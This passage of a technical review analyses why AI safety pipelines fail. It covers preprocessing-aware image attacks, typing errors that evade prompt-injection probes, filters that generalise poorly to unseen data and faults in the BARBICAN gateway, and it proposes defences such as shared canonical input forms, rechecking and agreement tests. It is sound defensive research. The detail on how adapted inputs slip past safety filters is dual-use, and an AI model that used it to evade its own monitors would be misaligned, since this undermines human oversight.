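Attackers who knew the preprocessing step regained the attack's full effectiveness against cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, and most of it against the other two resizing methods. Compression by a neural network still gave much of its protection even then. For publicly hosted image models, the researchers identified a common resizing setup with about 50 queries on average, so keeping the setup secret would probably not protect a service for long.

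The sevenfold figure overstates how much resizing hindered the uninformed attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the total change over the original image, which grows with the size of the image even if each pixel changes by the same amount. In the resizing tests, the original was 4.6 times as wide as the classifier's input (1,024 pixels against 224). With nearest-neighbour resizing, the uninformed attacker's total also rose by a factor of 4.6, so the typical change per pixel was the same as without resizing. With bilinear resizing, it was about 55% larger. Resizing helped the attacker who knew about the nearest-neighbour step, who needed less than a quarter of the change per pixel that the bare classifier required.

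Real services apply several preprocessing steps in a row, and knowing the steps helped attackers less there. In a harder test, forcing one particular wrong label took a distortion of 19.1 against the bare classifier. With resizing, cropping and JPEG compression combined, it took 283.1 for an attacker who didn't know the steps and 153.7 for one who did. After adjusting for the larger image, the attacker who knew the steps still had to change each pixel about 1.8 times as much as without preprocessing.

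### Attacking the resizing step and the model together

The original image-scaling attacks hide a whole second picture, and defences against them look for that picture or destroy it. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) tested five of these defences against attacks that hide only a slight change that fools the classifier. Four of the five left a weakness that made such attacks stronger.

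The next table gives the success rates of one attack after 20,000 queries. An attempt succeeded if it changed the label while keeping distortion within a fixed limit, which the researchers adjusted for image size.

| Target | Attack that ignores preprocessing | Attack adapted to preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 53% | not applicable |
| Classifier behind unprotected resizing | 60% | 90% |
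| Classifier behind a median filter and resizing | 34% | 67% |

The median filter lowered the success rate of the unadapted attack from 60% to 34%, so an operator who tested only that attack would have concluded that the filter worked. But the adapted attack succeeded more often against the defended pipeline than the unadapted attack did against the classifier alone.

The filter's protection depended on how far an attacker had to move the median. Replacing one picture with another takes large changes in brightness, but a disturbance that fools a classifier can be very small. The three detection methods also failed because the hidden changes were too slight to distinguish from normal variation in photographs.

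Only the version of the filter that picks a random neighbour instead of the median held up, and Gao and colleagues could not get around it even with full access to the system. On average, it weights all the pixels in the neighbourhood equally, as area averaging does. But it removes only the extra advantage the attacker gained from resizing, and the classifier itself is still vulnerable.

These results do not identify a single weakest stage, because the classifier alone failed in 53% of attempts and unprotected resizing raised that to 90%. Taking the resizing step into account also made attacks more successful on a commercial image analysis interface from the Chinese company Tencent, where the success rate rose from 21.8% to 51.7%.

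### Does the order of compression and attack matter?

JPEG compression can also help or hinder an attack, depending on whether it comes before or after the disturbance. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by an image's distance from the boundary at which a classifier would change its answer. Compression discards information and tends to move an ordinary image closer to that boundary, so a smaller disturbance added afterwards can be enough to change the answer. If the disturbance comes first, compression may erase part of it and move the image back towards the correct class.

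In one test on small photographs, a simple attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 23.4% on uncompressed images and to 8.5% when the attack came after compression. Most users of a service control an image only before the operator compresses it, so compression more often protects the classifier than weakens it. The weakening matters where somebody can alter the compressed copy before the classifier processes it. It may also help explain why informed attackers in the 2023 study needed less distortion with JPEG compression than without it.

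### Later tests on newer systems

More recent work confirms that routine preprocessing weakens attacks whose design did not account for it. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that researchers often overlook image compression. *MissClick* (2026) studies current models that read a screenshot and choose where to click. It reports that compression or blurring cut the success rate of an unadapted attack from about 75% to below 21%, but makes no claim about adapted attacks.

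Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, come closer to a replication because they changed one step at a time. They tested attacks meant to stop a system from matching a photograph to the person in it. Before such a system compares faces, a detector finds and crops the face, and software resizes the crop. The researchers kept the recognition model fixed and tried seven detectors and four resizing methods on 3,000 photographs of 300 people.

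The choice of detector mattered most. One attack always succeeded when the attacker and the system used the same detector, but its success rate fell as low as 22% when they used different ones. The resizing method made comparatively little difference, but Croft and colleagues used anti-aliased versions where available, so this is probably weak evidence about the narrow kernels that make image-scaling attacks possible. Designing the attack to work across many detectors and resizing methods improved its success by up to 27%.

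A face detector is a trained model used for preprocessing, like a language identifier in a text pipeline, so the result does not fit neatly into a comparison between simple preprocessing and learned filters. It also does not show how a current safety pipeline would perform against an attacker who knows its preprocessing, and there appears to be no published test of that.

### Learned filters and ordinary typing errors

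Linear probes help test whether preprocessing is the main weakness. They read the target model's own activations, so a parser differential cannot explain the attacks they miss.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to recognize malicious prompts, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. They then added ordinary typing errors to the test messages, such as mistyped letters and wrong capitals, changing an average of 3.3 characters per message. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without the errors and 85.4% with them, so it missed more than five times as many.

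The changes affected the models themselves much less. Another language model compared three models' answers to clean and altered prompts, and judged that the models had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of cases. That figure includes prompts with far heavier damage than the slips in the main test.

The probe was vulnerable because it read the model's activations at a single position at the end of the user's message. A typing error changed the direction of the activations by 43 to 56 degrees on average at the affected token, but less than 15% of this change remained about ten tokens later. An error near the end of the message could therefore disturb the probe even though the model went on to interpret the sentence correctly. A larger classifier reading the same position did no better.

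David and colleagues tried two remedies that kept the simple probe. In one, they retrained it on messages with random typing errors. In the other, they appended a short fixed text to each message and trained the probe to read at the end of that text.

| Version of the probe | Caught in clean messages | Caught in messages with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Retrained with typing errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
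| Reading after an appended text | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Retraining recovered only about 70% of the loss, even though the training data contained similar errors. Moving the reading position recovered nearly all of it and added less than 4 milliseconds when the model handled one request at a time. Probes that combine activations from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point in this test. But the one that averages all positions equally lost 16.8 points when every second word contained an error, compared with 6.9 points for the original probe.

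Tokenization may still have contributed to the 12-point loss, because the researchers did not control for it when they measured detection. When they measured activations, they chose only errors that left the number of tokens unchanged, and the large shifts still appeared, so the probe's weakness is real. They also tested detection with only one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

### Unfamiliar data

New kinds of text can hurt a classifier's performance more than typing errors do. Developers usually test a malicious-prompt classifier on examples from the same datasets it was trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead removed each dataset from training in turn and tested on it, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on unseen datasets. Across four models from three families, the drop ranged from 8.0 to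 16.5 percentage points.

In the usual test, a classifier can score well by recognizing which collection a prompt came from. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so the source alone was enough to classify their prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. This does not fully explain the drop in accuracy, which also occurred on collections that contained both kinds of prompt, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%. Removing 14 internal features that seemed to depend on particular collections hardly changed the result, and Fomin does not claim that such features cause the drop.

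The losses were also hard to predict. On a collection of attacks against AI agents, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks when it used Llama's activations and none when it used those of a small Qwen model. None of seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, closed the gap. They changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

Each model's preprocessing stayed the same throughout, so these failures come from the classifiers and their training data. David and colleagues found a similar drop with their larger set of collections. Five kinds of probe exceeded 99% accuracy in the usual test, but their AUCs on unseen collections were only 0.81 to 0.92, even without typing errors. Typing errors alone lowered the original probe's AUC only from 0.998 to 0.993.

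Both studies come from the security company Zenity, and Fomin worked on both, so they are not independent. Neither tested an adaptive attacker. *STACK* did, and it reports that a staged attack succeeded in 71% of attempts against a pipeline where an earlier method had succeeded in 0%. However, its targets were learned filters, not preprocessing steps.

This is good evidence that learned filters are often the weaker part, but the comparison is uneven. The studies of learned filters did not vary the preprocessing, so they could not have found a worse fault there. The image studies did vary the preprocessing, but the classifiers behind it were already easy to fool.

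### A preprocessing fault and a filter change in the same pipeline

BARBICAN allows a more direct comparison, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş repaired a preprocessing fault in the pipeline and also replaced learned filters. The classifier for borderline inputs had been using a tokenizer option meant for another family of models. The option inserted "unknown" tokens between words and lengthened one input from 29 tokens to 51. Correcting it raised the classifier's AUC from 0.392, which is worse than chance, to 0.855.

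Repairing the classifier hardly changed the pipeline's overall results. Recall fell from 80.67% to 80.34% because the repaired classifier called more inputs harmless, which let a few more attacks through. The false positive rate stayed at 4.16%. Almost 97% of the borderline inputs were attacks, and the gateway blocked most of them whatever the classifier decided. The few inputs that a "harmless" verdict could release were all attacks, so even a perfect classifier could not have improved the results by releasing any. Replacing the repaired classifier with Prompt Guard 2, a much better one, changed only 16 decisions.

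The same tokenizer fault had mattered far more in an earlier version of the gateway. About 40% of the borderline inputs were harmless then, and the classifier could release thousands of them. The researchers reran the versions from before and after the fault appeared. Recall was higher with the fault (97.8%, up from 90.8%), but so was the false positive rate (64.5%, up from 43.2%). The faulty classifier flagged almost everything it could have released. A later change to another component, a memory of known attacks, hid the fault, but no one had repaired it.

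Changing a learned filter had a larger effect when the filter came earlier in the pipeline. Putting Prompt Guard 2 into the stage that helps determine which inputs count as borderline changed 1,015 decisions. On a separate set of 900 attacks and 1,103 harmless texts, recall rose from 31.2% to 45.4%, and the false positive rate fell from 18.0% to 17.1%.

These figures come from one system that the researchers' own group built, and the project's generator produced 82% of the prompts in the main test. The separate set is more informative. On that set, Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78.2% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 16.9%. The full gateway, which includes the same filter, caught far fewer attacks and raised slightly more false alarms. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the rules that combine scores, route inputs and release them, which are neither preprocessing steps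 nor learned filters.

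## Designing and testing a pipeline so that every stage judges the same input

Much of BARBICAN's weakness seems to lie in the rules that connect its stages, so replacing a single component could not remove it. Other measures change these connections so that the filters judge what the target model will read, or limit the damage when the filters and the model read the input differently. Most come from ordinary software security, and few researchers have measured how well they work in AI pipelines.

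### One canonical form for every component

An operator can convert each input to a canonical form once, on arrival, and pass the result to every filter and to the target model. If *c* is the conversion, a filter reads *t(c(x))* and the target model reads *u(c(x))*. Anything *c* removes therefore reaches neither the filter nor the target model.

In the earlier calculation, three filters behind a faulty shared step missed 5.1% of harmful inputs. If the target model also reads that step's output, only the roughly 0.1% that all three filters misjudge gets through.

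A US defence security rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V-222605* (2025), requires developers of ordinary applications to choose a suitable canonical form and convert all user input to it before the software decides what a user may do. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute gives similar advice to Java programmers in *IDS01-J*, as does the Open Source Security Foundation to Python programmers in *Canonicalize Input Before Validating*.

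The choice of form is harder for an AI service. CMU SEI says NFKC is often the most suitable form for validating text, but NFKC changes 2⁵ to 25, so the target model would receive the wrong number. A reasonable compromise is to send NFC text to every component, also send the filter an NFKC copy, and block the message if the filter flags either version. This doubles the filter's work and can at most double its false positive rate.

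Tokenizers can also change the text after every stage has received the same input. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on faster tokenization, lists what several tokenizers do to text before splitting it. Qwen3-8B's tokenizer applies NFC and Llama 3.1's applies no normalization, so if the service has already converted a message to NFC, both models start from the same text. A filter built on uncased BERT still lowercases the message and strips its accents, so the text it judges can differ from what the models process.

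Sharing one form is harder for pictures. Suppose an operator shrinks the market photograph to 2,576 by 1,449 pixels, the size for Claude's high-resolution tier, and sends that copy to both Claude and ShieldGemma 2. ShieldGemma 2 would shrink it again, to 896 by 896. To avoid that, the filter would have to run six times instead of once, on crops arranged three across and two down, none of which shows the whole scene. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless crops and its errors are independent, it raises a false alarm on about 6% of harmless pictures.

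### Checking again after a transformation

A translation or resizing step can reveal content that an earlier check could not detect. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) therefore proposes running decoded or cleaned content through all the safety checks again. It argues that components in AI systems tend to trust whatever the previous component passes on, so successive stages treat a mistake as increasingly reliable.

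*Unvalidated Trust*, a preprint by a single author, Schwarz, describes 41 failure patterns. Schwarz tested many of them on commercial models in August and September 2025 but did not test the proposed defences. Countermind, an architecture that would combine those defences, has not been evaluated.

Rechecking a message after each transformation adds latency and false positives. A pipeline with four transformations would run its filter five times. At 19.3 milliseconds per run, the figure for the smaller Prompt Guard 2, the five runs would take almost 0.1 seconds for a short message. If each run had a 1% false positive rate and errors were independent, the filter would flag 4.9% of harmless messages. The real figure should be lower because the five versions of a message resemble one another.

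A pipeline can finish all the transformations first and check only the final version. This takes less computation, and it works if everything reaches the target model by one route. An agent that opens files and reads web pages keeps receiving new content, so it needs a check everywhere that content enters.

Sometimes software only has to recheck one property. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) presents a program that cuts long prompts into pieces and tokenizes them in parallel, with the same result as tokenizing the whole text. It looks for safe places to cut, such as a change from a letter to another kind of character. NFC normalization can make such a place unsafe. For example, it splits one Hindi letter into a base letter and a combining mark, so a slash after that letter now follows a mark, and the cut before the slash is no longer safe. The program therefore tests each proposed cut again on the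 normalized text. If the test fails, it doesn't make the cut, which slows it slightly but keeps the tokens correct.

Unlike repeating a check, repeating a conversion can change the input. MITRE warns developers not to decode the same input twice, because the second pass can introduce dangerous input after validation. The second pass can also damage harmless text. For example, a web design tutorial that shows how to write a special character in code would lose its example if the service decoded the page an extra time.

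### Comparing the raw and cleaned versions

Cleaning a message can destroy evidence that somebody tampered with it. Schwarz suggests a "dual-view" check that inspects both the raw bytes and the canonical text, and raises an alert if normalization removed control or formatting characters. The service would also log every character it dropped or replaced. Text with a risky character near program code or a database query would need approval under the service's policy before going further.

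An operator could put a number on the difference between the two versions:

*D* = (characters inserted, deleted or replaced) / (characters in the raw text).

The number of characters that preprocessing changes is easy to calculate but, by itself, a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Lower-casing an all-caps headline changes nearly every letter but keeps the meaning, while turning 2⁵ into 25 changes one character and reduces the value from 32 to 25. The kind of change matters more than the amount, so a useful alert would name the category of character involved.

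The comparison takes little computation, but the logs contain parts of users' private messages, so the operator has to protect them. The comparison also cannot replace a filter. In Schwarz's tests of invisible characters, models often produced harmful content even after preprocessing had stripped those characters, because the visible text was harmful too.

### When a check reaches no verdict

A filter can time out or return output that software cannot parse, and a language identifier may find no language above its threshold. If the pipeline fails open and lets the input through, as LLM Guard's language check does, an adaptive attacker can look for inputs that confuse the check. Failing closed removes that opportunity but also blocks harmless requests. It could block many of them with a filter such as WildGuard, which often returns unusable output on long texts.

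A slower check can settle most of these cases. Suppose that 0.5% of a million daily messages get no verdict. Blocking them all would stop 5,000 messages, most of them probably harmless. If a slower filter reaches a verdict on nine out of ten, the service has to block only 500 for lack of a verdict. The average delay hardly changes. With 20 milliseconds for the fast filter and 250 for the slow one, it is

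20 + 0.005 × 250 = 21.25 milliseconds.

An attacker can overload the slow filter with many confusing inputs, so the slow filter needs its own rule for failing closed. The slow filter should also read the target model's copy of the input, so that it does not share the fast filter's preprocessing faults.

Failing closed helps only when a component detects its own failure, which the verb-extracting program in Creanga and Dinu's study rarely did.

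Standards offer limited help on this point. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists testable requirements in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard*. The blog post *The first real standard for AI security* (2026) recommends a fail-closed requirement, number 10.6.4, as one of the places to start. Chapter 10 in version 1.0 of the standard covers a protocol that connects models to outside tools, so unless the numbering has changed, the requirement probably does not apply to safety filters in general.

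### Filtering the answer

A response filter checks the target model's output, so a fault in resizing or normalizing the input cannot hide the answer from it. This makes it a useful backup for every input-side failure described so far. SC Media reports that OWASP stresses checking content as it enters and leaves a language model pipeline.

The response filter still has a tokenizer, a length limit and languages it handles badly. Some response filters, including Anthropic's newer classifiers, also read the question. This context can reveal that an answer is harmful, but it also means that errors in preprocessing the question can affect the verdict again.

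The main drawback is delay. A service can hold back the answer until the filter has read all of it, which makes the user wait. If the service instead checks the answer as it appears, the user may read part of it before the filter intervenes. When an agent can send messages or delete files, the harm may happen before there is a final answer to check, so the service has to check the proposed action instead.

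OWASP also encourages developers to specify the format of an answer in advance and have software verify it. This check is fast and predictable, but *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) explains that passing it means only that the data meets the rules the software tested. The paper cites guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, that correctly formatted input can still be malicious. Similarly, an answer can pass the check and still be unsafe, such as a recipe that has every required field in the right format but lists almonds for a guest with a nut allergy.

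### Agreement tests

An agreement test runs the same harmless samples through the filter's preprocessing and the target model's preprocessing, then compares the results. It requires no attacks and no runs of the large models, so an operator can repeat it whenever a model or software library changes.

The idea has a precedent in software for phones. Developers often train an image model on powerful computers and then rewrite its preprocessing for a mobile app. Small mistakes are easy to make in the rewrite, and they cause no error message. For example, if the app scales brightness values to the wrong range, the model receives a washed-out picture but still recognizes some of what is in it. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for finding such mistakes.

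One tool records what happens at each step in the app, replays the same data through a reference pipeline with the correct preprocessing, and compares the accuracy of the two. If the app is less accurate, the tool compares the outputs layer by layer to find where they diverge. Short test programs then check for known faults. For example, one swaps the red and blue channels and checks whether the app's image now matches the reference pipeline's.

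Qiu and colleagues introduced one fault at a time into several image classifiers and measured the effect on accuracy.

| Fault in preprocessing | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7–19% loss |
| Brightness values in the wrong range | up to 20% loss |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% loss |

Routine logging added at most 3 milliseconds per picture. Recording every layer took between 14 and more than 100 seconds on a phone, but developers need to do so only when looking for a fault. Preprocessing faults mattered less in a text sentiment test.

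Changing the resizing method had the smallest effect on ordinary accuracy, but image-scaling attacks depend on this step. A developer who compared outputs only after a large drop in accuracy would probably never check it. For a safety filter, the comparison should therefore run even when the average results look normal.

*ML-EXRAY* measures the difference between two outputs as the root-mean-square error divided by the range of values. Applied to pixels *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* on the scale from 0 to 255, this gives

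*E* = √(average of (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²) / 255.

In the earlier example with the two wires, area averaging produced the pixels 180 and 180, and bilinear scaling with a fixed width produced 120 and 210. The differences are 60 and 30, so *E* is about 0.19. Nearest-neighbour scaling, which produced 30 and 210, differs from area averaging by 0.42. All three methods would agree on a photograph of a plain wall, so the samples have to include material on which preprocessing steps tend to differ, such as fine stripes, small print and very wide pictures.

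Comparing tokens directly does not work for text because tokenizers have different vocabularies and split text differently. With the settings listed in *TokTier*, for example, the year 2026 becomes "202" and "6" in Llama 3.1 but four single digits in Qwen3. The operator can instead turn each stage's tokens back into text and compare the results, after deciding which differences to tolerate. A filter may work without capital letters, for instance, but it should not lose whole paragraphs to truncation. Schwarz proposes a narrower "tokenizer parity" test of how the safety and production tokenizers handle invisible characters, look-alike characters and text direction.

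Most preprocessing steps give the same result every time for the same input, so adding a new kind of test sample is usually more informative than adding another of the same kind. A thousand ordinary English messages, for example, reveal little about how a pipeline handles Persian spelling. An operator who rents the target model may be unable to inspect its preprocessing and have to rely on the provider's documentation.

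Agreement does not prove that either side is correct. Qiu and colleagues found that a compressed version of one image model scored 0% even with the simple reference code that developers use for debugging. They found the faulty layers by comparing the compressed model with the original. To catch misrouting, the test should also record the language label and the chosen route.

### One message in three scripts

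RAND, a US research organization, includes "strict input validation" in a list of security controls, but the effect on legitimate users depends on the exact rules.

Suppose a teacher is preparing a school exhibition and writes:

"Please write labels for a 2 m² carpet, a letter (نامه‌ای) and a photo of Москва."

The word in brackets is Persian for "a letter", and the last word is Russian for Moscow. The message has 80 characters, including the invisible one that Persian spelling requires. Several plausible rules would stop it.

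| Strict rule | Result | Less strict alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Permit only ASCII characters | Blocked | Permit the scripts of all supported languages |
| Reject text that NFKC changes | Blocked because of the ² | Use NFC, which leaves this message unchanged |
| Reject invisible characters | Blocked because of the Persian word | Permit them where the spelling needs them |
| Reject messages with several scripts | Blocked | Reject or review only words that mix scripts |
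| Require one confident language label | Possibly blocked | Use a multilingual filter |
| Reject if *D* exceeds 5% | Passes, with *D* at 2.5% | Judge the kind of change |

The last rule appears to work, but for the wrong reason. Applying NFKC and deleting the invisible character changes only two of the 80 characters, but it changes the meaning of the Persian word to "names of". If the teacher sent that word alone, deleting one of its seven characters would give a *D* of 14%, and the rule would block the message.

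The alternatives let every component receive the message exactly as the teacher typed it. However, they permit a larger range of inputs, which gives an attacker more options and requires a filter that can read all three languages. Sending doubtful messages to a slower check is therefore a better default than blocking them.

OpenSSF notes that software for several human languages needs a much larger character set than ASCII. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* sets its matching requirements for formal languages, such as document formats. Like the Unicode Consortium's rules for names, these requirements therefore need testing on ordinary messages.

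### Recommendations and measured results

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends testing the whole pipeline. Testers should send attacks through the system's interface instead of straight to the model, so that the test includes the production filters. They should use the same model versions, permissions and configuration as the live service, repeat each test, and run the tests again before deployment. For AI agents, OWASP also advises confirming that the safeguards work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether an attack defeated a safeguard or the safeguard never worked. Testers should report any threats they did not cover as findings.

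A test of this kind shows that an input got through, but not which step let it through. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends logging the preprocessing steps together with the model version, the detection signals and any blocking action, which would let an operator trace the cause. AWS advises testing agents with prompts ranging from potentially harmful to valid, and the teacher's message belongs in such a test set.

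All of this is advice, though OWASP's verification standard words its 191 requirements so that an auditor can test them. It recommends at least the second of its three levels for most production systems. But passing such a test doesn't show that meeting the requirement reduces attacks. For each measure, the next table lists the closest measurements of its effect on attacks.

| Measure | Closest measured result | Main limitation |
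|---|---|---|
| Shared canonical form | None for a whole AI pipeline | Benefit rests on reasoning |
| Repeated checking | Rereading texts in short segments raised F1 from 0.65 to 0.82 and false positives from 17% to 29% | Same text both times, with no transformation in between |
| Comparing versions | Comparing full-size and shrunken images cut attack success from 42.5% to 15.0% after attackers adapted | Only 70 harmless images, and ten readings per image |
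| Failing closed | None | Effect depends on how often checks reach no verdict |
| Reading answers together with questions | Serious weaknesses per query fell by about half | Only two weaknesses found in the newer system |
| Agreement tests | Found preprocessing faults that cost image classifiers up to 39% accuracy | Phone apps, with no attacker |

Schwarz outlines an experiment that could fill some of the gaps. Testers would measure a system with no defences, then with each defence alone, then with combinations of defences, and would include inputs adapted to the defences. Schwarz expects rechecking decoded content to reduce harmful output and perhaps increase refusals, but stresses that these are expectations. To isolate the effect of preprocessing, the testers would also have to keep the filters and the target model the same, and count how many harmless messages each version of the pipeline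 refuses.
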